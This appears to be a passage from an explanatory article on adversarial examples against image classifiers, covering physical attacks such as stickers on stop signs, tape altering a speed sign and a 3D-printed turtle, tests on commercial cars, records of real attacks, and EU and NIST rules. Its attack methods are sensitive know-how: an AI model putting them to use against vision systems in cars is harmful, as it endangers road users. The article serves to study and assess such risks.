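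*Homography Estimation with Convolutional Neural Networks Under Conditions of Variance* (2020) compared SIFT, a hand-engineered method, with neural networks at aligning pairs of images. At low noise, SIFT was more accurate, with a median error of 2.33 against 6.79 for the better network. With three times as much noise, SIFT failed on about two thirds of the pairs, and that network failed on about 1%.

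### Printed photographs, road signs and a turtle

In the first physical test, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio printed clean and altered photographs, then photographed the pages with a phone held roughly straight above them in normal indoor light. Inception v3 misclassified about two thirds of the pictures that FGSM had altered by up to 16 grey levels, compared with about a fifth of the clean ones. Changes made by attacks with many small steps survived printing and photographing less well. The changes were still fairly small, but *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the print was right in front of the camera, with little variation in distance or angle.

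*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the test with changes of 2 to 16 grey levels, and this time printing destroyed the changes made by ordinary FGSM and PGD. A modified attack computed the loss from a photograph of the printed page but left the printing out of the gradient calculation, a method that also defeats rounding defences. This reduced accuracy to zero in many cases. Small changes can survive printing, but this attack needs feedback from the printer and camera.

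An altered road sign has to fool a classifier from many distances and angles, and researchers have mostly used much larger changes for road signs. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier labelled it a speed limit sign, as they intended, in 100% of laboratory photographs and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. The stickers are obvious, though a passer-by might take them for graffiti. They cover only part of the sign but can change a pixel by more than 200 grey levels, far beyond the usual limits on perturbation size.

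The classifier also had an easier task than a car does, because it received a picture already cropped to the sign. A car needs a detector to find signs within the whole scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) notes that Jiajun Lu and colleagues tested the altered stop signs on standard detectors of the time, and the signs did not fool them.

Anish Athalye and colleagues extended the idea to solid objects in 2018. Instead of optimising for one view, their attack minimises the average loss over many simulated views:

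minimise the average, over transformations *t*, of J(t(x), chosen label)

Here *x* is the object's surface colouring, and each *t* is a random combination of rotation, distance, lighting and noise. The researchers 3D-printed a turtle with the resulting colours and photographed it from many angles. The network labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82% of the photographs, and labelled a baseball designed the same way "espresso" in 59% of its photographs. People would still recognise the turtle, but the colours on its shell are visibly strange.

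### Traffic sign recognition in commercial cars

Researchers had designed most of these attacks using the same network they then tested. A car maker's system is secret, so an attacker has to rely on transfer. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports attacks that consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 to find out how general this was.

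The researchers reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a detector, and computed the stickers for each attack using two public detectors. One car recognised both stop signs and speed limit signs, and the other three recognised one kind each, which made 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times at 5 miles per hour, in a rooftop car park in sunny weather.

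In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, which both involved a stop sign and the same car, it missed the sign every time. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests.

Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory may be part of the reason. They showed a sign to each parked car for as little as one second and then hid it. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory a minute later, and dropped it only after driving past the place where it had been. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the car could detect the sign. If there are ten independent chances and the attack works 90% of the time, it hides the sign in only 35% of drives. Memory makes fake signs more effective, because they need to work only once. Over the same ten chances, a fake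 that works 10% of the time succeeds at least once in 65% of drives.

This arithmetic is a good reason to test whole systems. But memory cannot explain the pattern of results, because the car that missed the altered stop signs had a memory and the only car without one recognised every sign.

Three drives per combination are also few. An attack that works half the time would fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. At 5 miles per hour, the cars had more time to detect each sign than they would at normal road speeds. The team estimates that its results apply to at least a third of US systems sold in 2023, but this estimate counts every car sold by five brands, and the team tested only one model each from four of those brands. The results are good evidence that these published attacks do not transfer reliably, but weaker evidence about whether an attacker could succeed by buying the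 target car and designing an attack for it.

### Recorded attacks and cheaper methods

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They searched in 2022, so their result cannot rule out attacks since then.

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" also examines phishing pages, whose makers have a clear motive to evade detection. In July 2022 alone, a security company's deep-learning detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages. Most were unlike its training examples, and a small sample of the rest contained tricks that had been known for decades. This supports the paper's title, but the sample excludes pages that the detector confidently misclassified, which a good gradient attack can produce.

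In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries and relied on its knowledge of phishing instead of an optimisation program. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose whichever working method takes the fewest resources, and must beat a whole system, not just one model. Facebook's spam defence, for instance, has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) adds that real attackers need not keep their changes imperceptible.

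Known cases involving images fit this argument. ATLAS, a list of attacks on AI systems kept by the US research organisation MITRE, includes two people in China who got past a tax office's face recognition. They turned bought photographs into moving faces, fed them in through a hijacked phone camera, and collected about $77 million using fake invoices. In 2020, researchers at McAfee lengthened the middle stroke of the 3 on a 35 mph sign with black tape, and older Teslas read it as 85. Neither attack required computing a gradient. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews many of the ATLAS cases and notes that in some of them academics attacked real systems without malice, which leaves it unclear who would attack such systems in practice.

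The lack of recorded attacks is still weak evidence that classifiers are safe. A nearly invisible change leaves little evidence, so an operator would probably log the result as an ordinary mistake. Companies also have reasons not to publish successful attacks. If only one attack in 100 became publicly known, there would be about a 60% chance that 50 attacks left no public record. And if attackers prefer other methods because they are easier, the lack of recorded attacks mostly reflects how easy those methods are. That could change if defenders blocked those methods, or if more money came to depend on a classifier's answer. Apruzzese's team likewise wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to its own question about whether real attackers compute gradients.

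### What the rules require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their use. It treats ordinary disturbances and attacks separately. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, for example through backups. They must also resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour. The article explicitly requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples and tampering with training data.

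Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets no perturbation budget, norm or minimum robust accuracy. The "appropriate" level of robustness depends on the circumstances, and the article calls for the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. This flexibility seems sensible, since a network could pass a test with perturbations of up to 8/255 and still fail on images with stickers or fog, but it gives manufacturers little idea how much robustness is enough. Article 15 does not apply directly to traffic sign recognition in cars, because the Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to the EU's vehicle rules.

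These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as some kinds of biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028 to AI that is part of products already under EU safety law.

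The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an updated taxonomy of attacks in March 2025. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities, and by when in the system's life they happen. Adversarial examples are classed as "evasion" attacks, which happen after training. "Poisoning" attacks corrupt the training data or the model itself. The taxonomy discusses adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as defenses against evasion, along with the loss of accuracy and extra computation they involve. It is voluntary guidance that gives engineers and regulators a shared vocabulary but sets no threshold that systems must meet.
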